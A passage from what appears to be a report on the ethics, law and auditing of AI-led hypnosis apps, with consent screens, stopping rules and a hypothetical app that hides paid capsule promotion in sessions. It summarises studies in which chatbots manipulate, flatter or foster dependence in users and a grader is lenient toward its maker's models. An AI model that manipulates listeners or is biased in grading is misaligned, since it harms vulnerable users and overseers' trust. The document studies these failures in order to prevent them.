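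Huetwohl's slides contain these questions but not the clinicians' answers, and she had no comparison group, so the exercise can't establish the effect of disclosure. However, it illustrates how easily a disclosure can fail, since a listener could have missed the small note on the trance slide that AI had been involved. The phrase "AI trance" is also vague, because software translated and spoke the words but they came from a German original. A consent screen should specify whether the AI writes the words, speaks them, decides what comes next or does all three.

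Experiments find that people respond less favourably to a voice when it is labelled as AI. Blake, Berman and Solomon, in *Perceptions of Therapists Identified as AI Generated or Human*, had 300 people listen to two recordings of a human therapist that had identical content. People rated the therapist's empathy, the treatment's credibility and its chances of success lower when told the therapist was AI-generated. Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues, in *The label effect in speech perception*, found that 200 listeners even preferred AI voices labelled "human" to human voices labelled "AI-generated".

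The AI label may also make people imagine less, which matters more for a guided session. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, played piano music to 300 Americans. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled as human-composed and 50% of those labelled as AI-composed, whoever had actually composed them. The difference is real but small, and nobody was guiding the listeners' imagination.

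None of these experiments measured response to suggestion, and a worse impression doesn't necessarily weaken that response. Cardeña and Terhune (2019) conclude from earlier research that experimenters can change what people expect, but that this doesn't reliably make them more responsive to suggestion. That conclusion doesn't fit well with the strong effect of the word "hypnosis" in Gandhi and Oakley's experiment, but it is still a reason to doubt that a modest drop in trust would ruin a session.

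Trials of open-label placebos test whether expectations can help people without deception. Patients in these trials know that their pill or spray contains no active drug. *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) reports an influential early trial on irritable bowel syndrome. Researchers usually tell patients that placebo effects are powerful, that the body responds automatically, that a positive attitude isn't necessary and that taking the placebo regularly matters.

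*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. The table gives the benefit over control groups in standard deviations.

| Trials or outcomes | Benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Outcomes that people reported themselves | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Objective outcomes | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |
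| With an encouraging explanation | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| Without one | 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.46 |

Placebos given openly seem to make people feel somewhat better, though some participants may have reported what the researchers hoped to hear. The explanation probably matters, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

The trial most like a relaxation app was less encouraging. Schienle and Unger (2021), in *Open-label placebo treatment to improve relaxation training effects in healthy psychology students*, gave 160 students a two-week course of muscle relaxation through an app, with or without a daily placebo. The placebo group completed more exercises (9.75 compared with 8.15), but the exercises were no more relaxing for them than for the other students, and more of them dropped out.

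In an experiment on hypnosis itself, researchers gave some participants the usual introduction to the Harvard scale and told others that hypnosis works as a placebo without deception. The two groups had similar expectations and responded about equally strongly. So a guide who explains that expectation produces part of the effect probably won't weaken it much.

This research concerns honesty about how a treatment works, not about who gives it, so it can't show that an AI label leaves sessions just as effective. But it weakens the argument that sessions need deception. A company can disclose the AI and then build expectations with true statements, such as that recorded hypnosis has helped many people. Even if the label makes sessions somewhat less effective, it is still worth using, because a listener who would refuse an AI guide hasn't agreed to one if they take part without being told.

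### During the session

The guide should keep to the agreed goal. In *Hypnosis on patients treated with adjuvant chemotherapy for breast cancer*, the therapist first explained hypnosis to the patients. During hypnosis, the therapist's only suggestion was a reminder that they could return to the state by themselves, which had already been covered. The study shows that a therapist can work within such a limit, but not that the limit prevents harm.

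A strict limit will sometimes seem cold. If a listener who came for help with sleep starts talking about her father's death, the guide shouldn't make grief a new goal, because she would be agreeing to it in the middle of a session. The guide could end the session gently and ask her afterwards what she wants to do.

Listeners need several ways to stop a session, because any one of them can fail. Volunteers in *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements* said "yes" during the induction to report that their eyes had closed, so people can give a simple spoken signal at that point. But those were cooperative volunteers in a brain scanner, and a frightened person at home might not speak up. Listeners could tap their phone instead, but this may not work if the guide has just suggested that their arms are too heavy to lift. The guide should never suggest that someone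 can't move, speak or open their eyes. This rules out several standard suggestions that some hypnotists use to convince people that hypnosis is working.

The guide should also end the session if the person stops responding. It can check by asking at set points whether to continue. This protects people who freeze, but it will interrupt some who are enjoying the session. In a sleep session, silence usually means the person has fallen asleep, so the guide could ask only once, near the start, avoid giving suggestions that would need to be cancelled later, and gradually fade out.

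A session should not include sales pitches, political messages or suggestions that bind the listener to the guide. Ordinary chatbots can change people's opinions and purchases, and labelling books as "Sponsored" didn't reliably protect shoppers, so a ban is safer than a label. A ban would cost the company some revenue, but listeners would lose almost nothing because a session can work without this content.

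Suggestions that build a relationship with the guide are harder to define, because a kind voice is part of the service. One workable test is whether the listener could follow the suggestion without the product. A suggestion to practise a breathing exercise tomorrow passes, but a suggestion to look forward to tomorrow's talk with the guide fails.

### After the session

Every session except one meant for sleep should finish with a de-induction to restore alertness, even if the listener cuts the session short. *Promoting Safety in Hypnosis* links some unwanted effects to a failure to restore alertness, and notes that most are mild and brief. But students who exercised and chatted after a suggestibility test had about as many after-effects as those who didn't. The evidence for de-induction is therefore modest, but the procedure takes only a minute or two.

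The app can then ask users to rate their alertness from 1 to 10 and compare the answer with a rating from before the session. The instructions for the ASCH alertness scale suggest reminding people to notice their surroundings and how they are thinking before they answer. A high score shouldn't count as permission to drive, because a drowsy person may still misjudge their own alertness and an app can't watch their posture as a clinician would.

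Sanger and Pietras recommend that trials also check for acute distress, worsening symptoms and dissociation during and after the procedure. An app can do this with a few private questions, as long as someone reads the answers and can arrange help.

Users should also receive a transcript, which would let them or a therapist check what the guide suggested. A transcript won't necessarily correct a false memory, since people in Laurence and Perry's experiment still believed the suggested noise was real after hearing a recording of their session. Transcripts are also sensitive, and a partner or employer might find one. Users should be able to delete the transcript, though the company may then be unable to investigate a complaint.

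The company should make no offers until at least the day after a session. It can't impose the same delay on other decisions, but it can advise people not to stop a medicine, leave a job or accuse a relative because of something that came up in a session. The evidence for a one-day wait is weak, since the effects of persuasion can last for weeks. The main benefit of waiting is that it gives people time to talk to someone else.

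### Children and people at higher risk

Wells notes that the age of consent to treatment varies between US states, and that a legal representative consents for anyone under that age. An app can't easily tell whether a parent or a child ticked the consent box, and stronger age checks require more personal data. A parent's consent isn't always enough. Cherry warns clinicians that people will ask them to hypnotise a child into doing homework, which serves the parent's wishes more than the child's.

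Clinical work with children involves far more human contact than an app does. The protocol *Hypnotherapy for procedural pain, itch, and state anxiety in children*, for children with burns, includes an interview before any hypnosis, partly to build rapport. Adaptive AI-led hypnosis should be for adults only until trials with children show that it is safe. A clinician could still listen to a fixed recording and then give it to a child. The adults-only rule would keep some children from a useful treatment, especially where there are few therapists.

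Sanger and Pietras would decide whether people with psychiatric conditions can enter a trial by whether they can understand and consent, rather than by diagnosis alone. They would postpone entry during active psychosis, severe persecutory beliefs or severe dissociation if these interfered with consent or safety. This is fairer than a blanket ban, but a clinician has to judge each case. An app that relies on a questionnaire should exclude more people, including anyone with a history of psychosis whose clinician hasn't agreed. Some people will hide their history to get in, so the guide should also avoid mystical imagery and claims of special knowledge with all users.

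People with trauma may benefit from suggestion, but Sanger and Pietras judge that the psychiatric evidence mostly supports it as an addition to other treatment, which is different from using an app alone at night. A safer session would let the user choose the place to imagine, keep their eyes open if they prefer and skip any instructions to focus on the body, and it would not explore the past. Anyone who may later testify about an assault should be told before agreeing to hypnosis that it could affect whether a court accepts their testimony.

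### When someone asks a general chatbot

General chatbots usually have no consent screen for hypnosis, and people can ask them for anything. Cherry lists requests that clinicians hear after training, including finding a lost passport, finishing a marathon, visiting a past life and remembering something bad that may have happened in childhood. A chatbot could reasonably help with the marathon, but it should decline to search for the childhood memory and explain that hypnosis can create convincing false memories.

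Refusing every request would send people to recordings and apps that may be worse. The chatbot could instead offer a short relaxation text that the user reads with their eyes open, or apply the full set of safeguards before leading a session aloud. If the user wants a script for someone else, the chatbot should ask whether that person knows and agrees. Because it can't check the answer, it should refuse to write anything covert even if the user says yes.

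### An example of a consent screen and stopping rule

Suppose an adult wants to feel calmer at the dentist on Thursday. Before a 12-minute session, an app could show this screen:

> An AI will write and speak this hypnosis session. No person will check it first or listen to it. Our company earns money from subscriptions. The artificial voice copies an actor who agreed to this. Your goal is to feel calmer at the dentist. The guide will suggest slow breathing, a relaxed jaw and a place that you choose. It will also teach you to press your thumb and finger together as a cue in the dentist's chair. You can leave out the cue now or stop using it later. The guide will not explore your past, suggest that you cannot move or speak, sell you anything, or discuss politics or your relationship with it. Many people feel relaxed, and some notice little. A few feel dizzy, anxious or upset. If you do, stop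 and look around the room. Do not listen while driving. Talk to a clinician first if you have seizures, have had psychosis, or often feel unreal or detached. To end the session, say "stop" or tap the screen. The guide will ask three times whether to continue, and will end the session if you do not answer. Choose yes or no for each: letting the phone listen for "stop", using your heart rate, and saving a transcript. What will happen if you do not answer the guide?

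The three choices default to "no", and the session works whichever the user picks. The last question checks that the user has understood the rule about silence. The screen takes perhaps a minute and a half to read, which will put some people off, so regular users could see only what has changed.

The app would then follow this stopping rule:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The listener says "stop" or taps the screen | Stop mid-sentence and begin the de-induction, without asking why |
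| The listener says they are frightened or upset | Do the same, then offer ways to reach a person |
| No answer to a check-in after 10 seconds | Ask once more, with a soft tone |
| No answer after another 15 seconds | Stop all suggestions and begin the de-induction |
| No response two minutes after the de-induction | Sound an ordinary alarm, then alert a contact if the user has named one |
| The connection fails | Play a de-induction stored on the phone |

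These timings are guesses that a developer would have to test. If relaxed, contented listeners missed both prompts at 5% of check-ins, about 14% of sessions with three check-ins would end early (1 − 0.95³). A developer might accept that rate for new users and check in less often once someone has completed several sessions without trouble.

Suppose the listener rated her alertness at 8 before the session and doesn't answer the second check-in. The guide asks again, waits, and then brings her out of the session. She now rates her alertness at 5, so the app asks her to stand up, drink some water and stay off the road, then asks for another rating ten minutes later. It neither offers to resume the session nor shows her a subscription page.

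## Laws and professional rules

Those safeguards are optional for a company unless a law or contract requires them. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on AI-led hypnosis, so the evidence on its legal position comes from statutes, official guidance and lawyers' commentary. Applying these to a real product takes some guesswork.

An invented case helps to test these laws and rules. A company sells AI-written hypnosis for anxiety through an app for €10 a month. Halfway through a session, the guide links the listener's calm to a brand of magnesium capsules that cost €15 a month. The brand pays the company for each sale, and the company doesn't tell the listener.

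### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans an AI practice only if four conditions all hold:

1. Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
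4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and new bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but no change to the manipulation ban.

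The fullest guide to the four conditions is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the ban authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

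The capsule app meets the first condition if the company offers it in the EU. The Commission also expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation. Someone who privately uses a chatbot to hypnotise a friend has no duties under the Act as a user, but the chatbot's provider still does.

### Whether hypnosis is a prohibited technique

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques are things people don't consciously notice, such as words played very quietly or masked by other sounds. Relaxing the listener doesn't by itself make a suggestion subliminal. A brand name whispered under recorded rain would qualify, but one spoken clearly to a listener who is awake probably wouldn't. Suggestions played after the listener falls asleep are harder to classify, because they are audible but the listener isn't aware of them.

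"Purposefully manipulative" fits hypnosis better. The European Commission uses this term for techniques that undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors that make individuals more susceptible to influence". A hypnotic induction deliberately creates such a situation. The ban can apply even if people know that something is trying to influence them, provided they can't control or resist the influence.

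The company could reply that an induction raises suggestibility only modestly and that listeners can refuse suggestions. That is a fair defence of hypnosis in general, but it is weaker for an advertisement that the company chose to place just after asking listeners to stop judging what they hear.

The hidden payment might also make the technique deceptive. The Commission describes deception as presenting false or misleading information, so the company would argue that it had only not mentioned the payment. That argument would fail if the guide falsely claimed that the capsules deepen hypnosis.

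The ban can apply even if nobody at the company intended to manipulate users. The Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, so the ban could cover software that tries many wordings and keeps whichever sells the most capsules. The Commission excludes incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions.

Users' consent protects the app's hypnosis but not its advertising. The Commission would allow an AI system to teach a language by subliminal techniques if it operates openly and users freely agree. Its example closest to hypnosis is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy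 habits. The app's suggestions about anxiety would also meet that condition, but its suggestion about capsules would not.

The Commission also accepts subliminal techniques in psychological treatment that follows medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent. An app with no clinician and no medical standards to follow could hardly rely on this exception.

### Distorted behaviour and significant harm

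The third condition requires a substantial influence on behaviour. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone's decision changed, only that the technique was likely to change it. The Commission would normally consider the average member of the targeted group, here people with anxiety, but would allow authorities to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

There is little scientific evidence on this condition. A regulator could cite Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books, but its participants were alert and typing. The company's sales figures would be better evidence if they showed that the same message sold many more capsules during a session than the next morning.

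The case probably fails because the harm to each person is too small. The European Commission assesses how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. It considers how many people are harmed, but also expects the effect on each of them to be significant. If the session persuaded 10,000 extra people to buy the capsules, they would spend €150,000 a month in total, but each would lose only €15, which few authorities would call significant.

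The table applies the conditions to four versions of the case. The answers are judgements, since no authority has decided any of them.

| What the guide encourages | Prohibited technique? | Significant harm? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying €15 capsules, after the listener has agreed to sponsored suggestions | Doubtful | No | No |
| Buying €15 capsules, with the payment hidden | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
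| Buying a worthless €3,000 "anxiety cure", with the payment hidden | Probably | Probably | Probably, if the session distorts the decision |
| Replacing a prescribed medicine with the capsules | Probably | Yes, for many listeners | Probably, if the session distorts the decision |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also finds that the threshold for the ban is high and partly subjective. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the largest fines.

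Article 5(1)(b) may be a little easier to use against an anxiety app. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, though it still requires significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that influences people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. A long-term anxiety disorder might count as a disability, but ordinary nerves before an exam would not. The Commission excludes loneliness from this ban, although exploiting it could still break Article 5(1)(a).

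### Other European rules

EU consumer law suits the capsule case better because it does not require significant harm. It prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and a trader can break it by hiding the commercial purpose of a message. A regulator could therefore act against the undisclosed advertisement without proving anything about trance.

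As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* explains, the Act has also required providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. People in distress, or at risk of becoming attached to the system, may need repeated reminders. But a listener who plays a finished recording may not be "interacting" with an AI. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. These marks are meant to be read by software, so a listener with closed eyes may never learn of them.

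Other duties depend on what the company claims its app does. Software intended to treat an illness can be a medical device, while software for lifestyle and well-being is not. If the anxiety app is a device that needs an outside assessment, it will also count as high-risk under the AI Act. The company would then have to manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight, but according to White & Case, these duties don't begin for medical devices until 2 August 2028.

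### American rules on therapy, companions and advertising

The strictest state law on AI therapy is Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025. It prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, which seems to include hypnosis sold for anxiety. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, but the Act doesn't specify whether each customer or each session is a separate violation.

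The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and don't claim to offer therapy. It isn't clear whether an AI guide that talks with its user counts as "material". The law forbids licensed psychologists to let an AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients, even under supervision, yet an unlicensed company could try to sell much the same session as self-help.

A 2025 Utah statute, HB 452, requires mental health chatbots to identify advertisements clearly and disclose any sponsorship, and it restricts the use of what people type to target advertising. Hiding the payment for the capsules would therefore be unlawful if the app counts as a mental health chatbot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) is separate guidance for licensed therapists.

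HB 452 excludes software that only provides scripted output, such as guided meditations. A fixed recording would therefore be exempt, but a guide that discusses the user's anxiety and then writes a new session probably wouldn't be. Of the laws discussed here, HB 452 comes closest to distinguishing a recording from an adaptive AI guide.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. An AI guide that remembers its listener and chats between sessions might qualify, but a voice that only reads out a generated script probably wouldn't. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know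 to be minors to take breaks. The law doesn't prohibit chatbots from suggesting products. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes medical claims from wellness claims, as the EU does. Under its general wellness policy, a company can market a low-risk product for relaxation or stress management without FDA review, but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder makes software a medical device. "Hypnosis for anxiety" is ambiguous because people use "anxiety" for both an illness and passing worry. The FDA would consider the advertising and the product as a whole, not just the name.

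The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act regardless of what the company calls its product. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and its 2015 policy on disguised advertising treats a promotion as deceptive if consumers can't recognise it as advertising. The FTC can also challenge health claims that lack good evidence. In 2016 the company behind the Lumosity brain-training games paid $2 million to settle such a case.

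Under the FTC's policy on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial injury. The capsule company's 10,000 customers could therefore matter more under US law than under EU law. The FTC must also show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, which is easier when a payment is hidden and consumers have their eyes closed. The law's main weakness is that the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation, though it can order the company to stop.

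### Hypnosis laws without a human hypnotist

The UK's *Hypnotism Act 1952* requires permission to hypnotise a person at an entertainment open to the public. It also prohibits hypnotising anyone under 18 there, unless the hypnotist had reasonable cause to think they were older. The Act is still in use. Cheshire East Council's *Regulation of Hypnotism*, last reviewed in July 2026, tells performers to apply for permission, and Buckinghamshire Council's *Hypnotism* requires written consent from the licensing authority.

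The Act's definition of hypnotism fits AI well. It includes any process intended to produce a trance in which a person becomes more susceptible to suggestion, and it doesn't mention a human hypnotist. The offence applies to a "person", but in British statutes that word normally includes companies. A theatre company that put an AI hypnotist on stage would therefore probably need permission.

The capsule app falls outside the Act for a different reason. A customer listening in bed is not at an entertainment to which the public is admitted. The Act also exempts hypnosis used to treat disease outside entertainment, and its definition excludes self-induced hypnosis. An app company might argue that customers hypnotise themselves when they press play, but this argument is strained because they are following someone else's induction. Winchester City Council's *Hypnotism* tells performers that broadcast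 shows need a permit too. That could matter for a livestream, though the Act refers only to entertainments at a place.

Britain's broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, doesn't allow a hypnotist to broadcast a full verbal routine or perform straight to camera, because viewers might be hypnotised. These rules apply only to broadcasters, so they don't stop an app from selling such a routine to its users.

In the United States, most restrictions apply to the practitioner. *The Wild West of YouTube Hypnotherapy* (Lee-Sam, 2026) reports that most states allow people to practise hypnosis without a licence if they stay within non-therapeutic limits. Connecticut and Washington require registration but no formal education. California exempts hypnosis from its psychology licensing rules only when people use it for vocational or avocational self-improvement. Lee-Sam relies partly on trade associations and training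 schools, so a company would need to check each state's law.

Breaking these rules can lead to prosecution. George Kenney, a high-school principal in Florida, hypnotised as many as 70 students, staff and others over five years. In 2012 he pleaded no contest to two charges of practising therapeutic hypnosis without a licence. Three of the students had died, two by suicide and one in a car crash, and the school board later paid each family $200,000. The settlement didn't establish that hypnosis had caused the deaths. A prosecutor could charge Kenney because he had conducted the sessions himself. If an AI had led them, the prosecutor would have to argue that the company providing it was practising without a licence, and few licensing laws were written to cover that.

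Lee-Sam also discusses Section 230, the federal law that shields YouTube from liability for videos its users upload. Courts haven't settled whether the law also protects a company whose own AI writes the session, but the company has a weaker claim because no outside user supplied the words.

Professional codes have the same limitation as licensing. The American Society of Clinical Hypnosis' rules on selling recordings don't bind a software company, though a member who approves the company's templates would still have to follow the rules. In the UK, anyone can call themselves a hypnotherapist and registration is voluntary, so even a human who is expelled from a professional body can keep practising.

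### Developers' policies and app stores

The company that supplies the language model may impose stricter rules than any of these laws. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. They also restrict tailored advice that requires a licence unless a professional is involved. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits Claude from influencing people in ways that bypass their rational agency. Businesses that build on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests.

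Neither policy requires significant harm, as the AI Act does, so the capsule suggestion would probably break both. It is less certain how the policies apply to hypnosis itself, in which people are asked to set aside critical thought but have chosen to do so for their own benefit. Enforcing OpenAI's policy depends on someone discovering the misuse, while enforcing Anthropic's depends on the model detecting it, which is difficult if the app sends only a harmless-looking request to mention magnesium. A company can avoid both policies by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

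App stores mainly give parents an age rating, which Apple bases on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Apple's store rates *Easy Meditation & Hypnosis* 9+. The app sells 110 sessions recorded by a human hypnotherapist, including "Anxiety Free", "Let Go Of The Past" and "Make Money with the Law of Attraction". According to its description, hypnosis makes the subconscious "unusually receptive", but customers will accept only suggestions that fit their values. The same seller's hypnosis app *Emerge Healing* is rated 13+, perhaps because its catalogue includes a session called "Great Sex".

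A British stage hypnotist may not hypnotise a 17-year-old in front of an audience, but an app store rates a hypnosis app as suitable for a 9-year-old, who may use it alone. The cases differ partly because the stage rule also protects volunteers from humiliation. Still, the ratings seem to reflect sexual and violent content much better than suggestion, and neither of these ratings would warn a parent about a guide that adapts to the user.

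### Products sold as relaxation

If the capsule company removed the words "hypnosis" and "anxiety" from its advertising and called the app "Deep Calm", but left every session unchanged, it would then have a good argument that the app isn't a medical device in the EU or the United States. It could also claim the self-help exemption in Illinois and avoid most hypnotherapy licensing. Judging by Gandhi and Oakley's experiment, the sessions would still influence users, though less than before the name change.

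The rules that still apply are the EU's manipulation ban, consumer law and the FTC's powers. A regulator usually needs a complaint or other evidence before using them. Every generated session differs, so there may be no such evidence unless the company keeps transcripts.

Lawmakers could close much of this gap by regulating what a session does instead of what a company calls it. They could start with the 1952 Act's definition, which covers any process intended to make people more susceptible to suggestion. That definition would be far too broad for a licensing requirement, since it might include a free bedtime meditation that doesn't sell anything. It would do less damage as the basis for a narrow ban on paid promotion during such sessions. Honest meditation companies wouldn't have to change anything, and regulators wouldn't have to prove that the listener was in a trance or that €15 was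 a significant loss.

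## How to audit an AI-led session product

Rules about what a guide may say, such as a ban on paid promotion during sessions, work only if someone can check what guides say. An audit would have to examine what the guide says to many kinds of users, whether a session makes people easier to influence, and what happens to users at home.

Nobody appears to have published such an audit of AI-led hypnosis or meditation. Some of the methods described here are well established, but researchers developed them for ordinary typed chatbot conversations, persuasion experiments or trials of human-led hypnosis. The rest of the audit is a proposal.

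| Layer | Established methods | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Simulated users; AI graders checked against people | Scoring sessions for leading memory questions, sales content, missing de-inductions and failure to stop |
| People | Randomised experiments; suggestibility scales; debriefing | Testing an unrelated message after a session led by an AI or a human |
| Use in the field | Questionnaires about adverse events | Follow-up of heavy use; a fixed set of tests after every update; scoring sessions on the user's phone |

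### Generating sessions with simulated users

Auditors can have a language model play the user. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four people, including a 22-year-old student and a recently widowed retiree, in 800 conversations with eight models. In some conversations, the simulated user treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it or came to depend on it, over as many as 12 exchanges. In control conversations, the same characters did none of this. When the user escalated in all three ways at once, six of the models encouraged this behavior significantly more than in the control conversations.

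An audit of a session product could work similarly. The auditors might invent 20 users and give each one ten goals. For each goal, the user would cooperate in some sessions, ask for something outside the goal in others, and fall silent in the rest. Running each combination of user, goal and behavior five times would produce 3,000 sessions. The users should include people the safeguards are meant to protect, such as someone with a history of psychosis and someone who wants to find the cause of a fear.

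Experts rated Wu and colleagues' scripts for invented users only on how well they followed the teaching method, how personal they were and how good they were overall. A script could score highly on all three and still contain a leading question about childhood.

Ordinary software can do part of the scoring by searching for product names and prices, checking that a de-induction comes at the end, and detecting any suggestion that follows the word "stop". The auditors should test whether users can stop a session on real phones, with whispered commands, background noise and a lost connection. If the system reads the user's pulse, they could feed in a heart rate that never falls and check whether the session still ends. They should also transcribe the finished audio, because a script wouldn't reveal words mixed in under the music.

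Graders need judgement to decide whether a suggestion falls outside the agreed goal and whether a question about the past is leading. To assess the suggestions, they can check the transcript against the list of suggestions that the user agreed to.

Simulated users are better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. In tests by Akbulut and colleagues, a model used manipulative techniques more than twice as often in replies to simulated users as to real ones, whether or not the researchers had told it to manipulate people.

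### Reading whole transcripts

Many failures appear only late in a conversation. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who kept insisting on something false for up to 25 turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro had endorsed the falsehood or never corrected it in 51% of conversations by the fifth turn and 97% by the last turn. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 25% and 65%.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a less combative test. It simulated everyday conversations with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and each model replied five times per conversation. The models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, and 94% of the failures that the grader cited came after the first reply.

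Reading every reply separately would not solve the problem. The grader in *SPINE* received only the latest exchange, which was enough because it had the correct answer to look for. It would probably have missed the cupboard memory in the earlier example of a woman who fears lifts, because "Who closed the door?" is a leading question only if she hasn't already described someone closing it.

Whether warmth is safe also depends on context. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that 73–81% of replies in which open models validated a deluded user's feelings also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28–38% in matched conversations with users who were only distressed. The longer a model had accepted a deluded user's premises, the worse it scored on safety once the conversation turned towards harm (correlation −0.44).

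None of these tests covers long-term use. Most listeners won't argue with a guide for 25 turns, but they may return to it for months, and Singh and colleagues point out that the documented cases of harm often involved months of daily use. The auditors should therefore run some simulated users through 30 sessions in a row and read the transcripts alongside the summaries that the system saves. This would show whether the system had begun to treat a guess from the first week as fact by the fourth.

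### The limits of AI graders

Only an AI grader can cheaply read thousands of transcripts, and some graders do well. On conversations held back for testing, the grader in *FIGS* scored 0.63 for agreement with human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human graders agreed with one another about as well (0.60). In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), three AI graders voted on whether a model had given in to a patient's demands, and their verdicts matched those of two physicians almost perfectly. But the AI graders never reported that a model had avoided the issue, while one physician saw this in 5% of the same 95 conversations and the other in 11%.

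Graders are least accurate on borderline cases. Akbulut and colleagues' grader was 95% accurate on clear examples of manipulation but 57% accurate on difficult ones. People also found the difficult examples hard to judge, and experts agreed with the AI only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Two graders can also use the same scale differently. In *CoMPASS*, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the lowest score to 52% of replies and GPT-5.2 to 9%. They ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but disagreed on whether 10 of 24 planned comparisons showed a significant effect. An audit can therefore use an AI grader to compare two versions of a product, but a fixed pass mark would be stricter with some graders than with others.

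AI graders may also favour related models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, now old, for habits such as promoting their maker's products. The Gemini grader was more lenient than the other graders when Gemini models did this. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that graders sometimes report flaws that don't exist, and that they performed worse when researchers switched from English to Kinyarwanda. AI graders can also be too strict. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the most common disagreement was that the AI rated the potential for harm as high where a clinician saw best practice.

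People should read every transcript that an AI grader flags, along with a random sample of the rest. Suppose the grader finds no failures in 3,000 sessions. If it never misses one, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 (by a standard rule, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of sessions). At a million sessions a day, that could still mean 1,000 failures daily. If people have read only 300 of the transcripts and found no failures, their reading alone shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 100.

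### An experiment on special influence

Transcripts can't show whether a session gives the guide more influence than the same voice would have in ordinary conversation. To measure that, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups would have a 20-minute relaxation session, one led by an AI and one by a human. The other two would hear an AI or a human talk for 20 minutes about a neutral topic, such as how paper is made, with the same amount of interaction.

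Before the de-induction, or at the same point in the neutral audio, everyone would hear the same short message recommending one of two equally good notebooks. Participants would later choose one as a thank-you gift. The researchers would vary which notebook the message recommended, so that a prettier cover couldn't affect the result. These invented results show how to read the experiment:

| Guide | Chose the recommended notebook after neutral audio | After a session | Gain from the session |
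|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| AI | 52% | 67% | 15 points |

The AI was 12 points more persuasive than the human after the session and 2 points more persuasive after neutral audio, so the session added 10 points more with the AI than with the human. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction. Comparing only the two sessions would overstate it by 2 points. When about half of people choose each option, 10 points is roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

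An interaction is expensive to detect because it combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size *d* at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. With *d* = 0.2, this gives 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.04 = 784 people per group, or 3,136 in all. Detecting a session effect of the same size, averaged over both guides, would take only 196 people per group.

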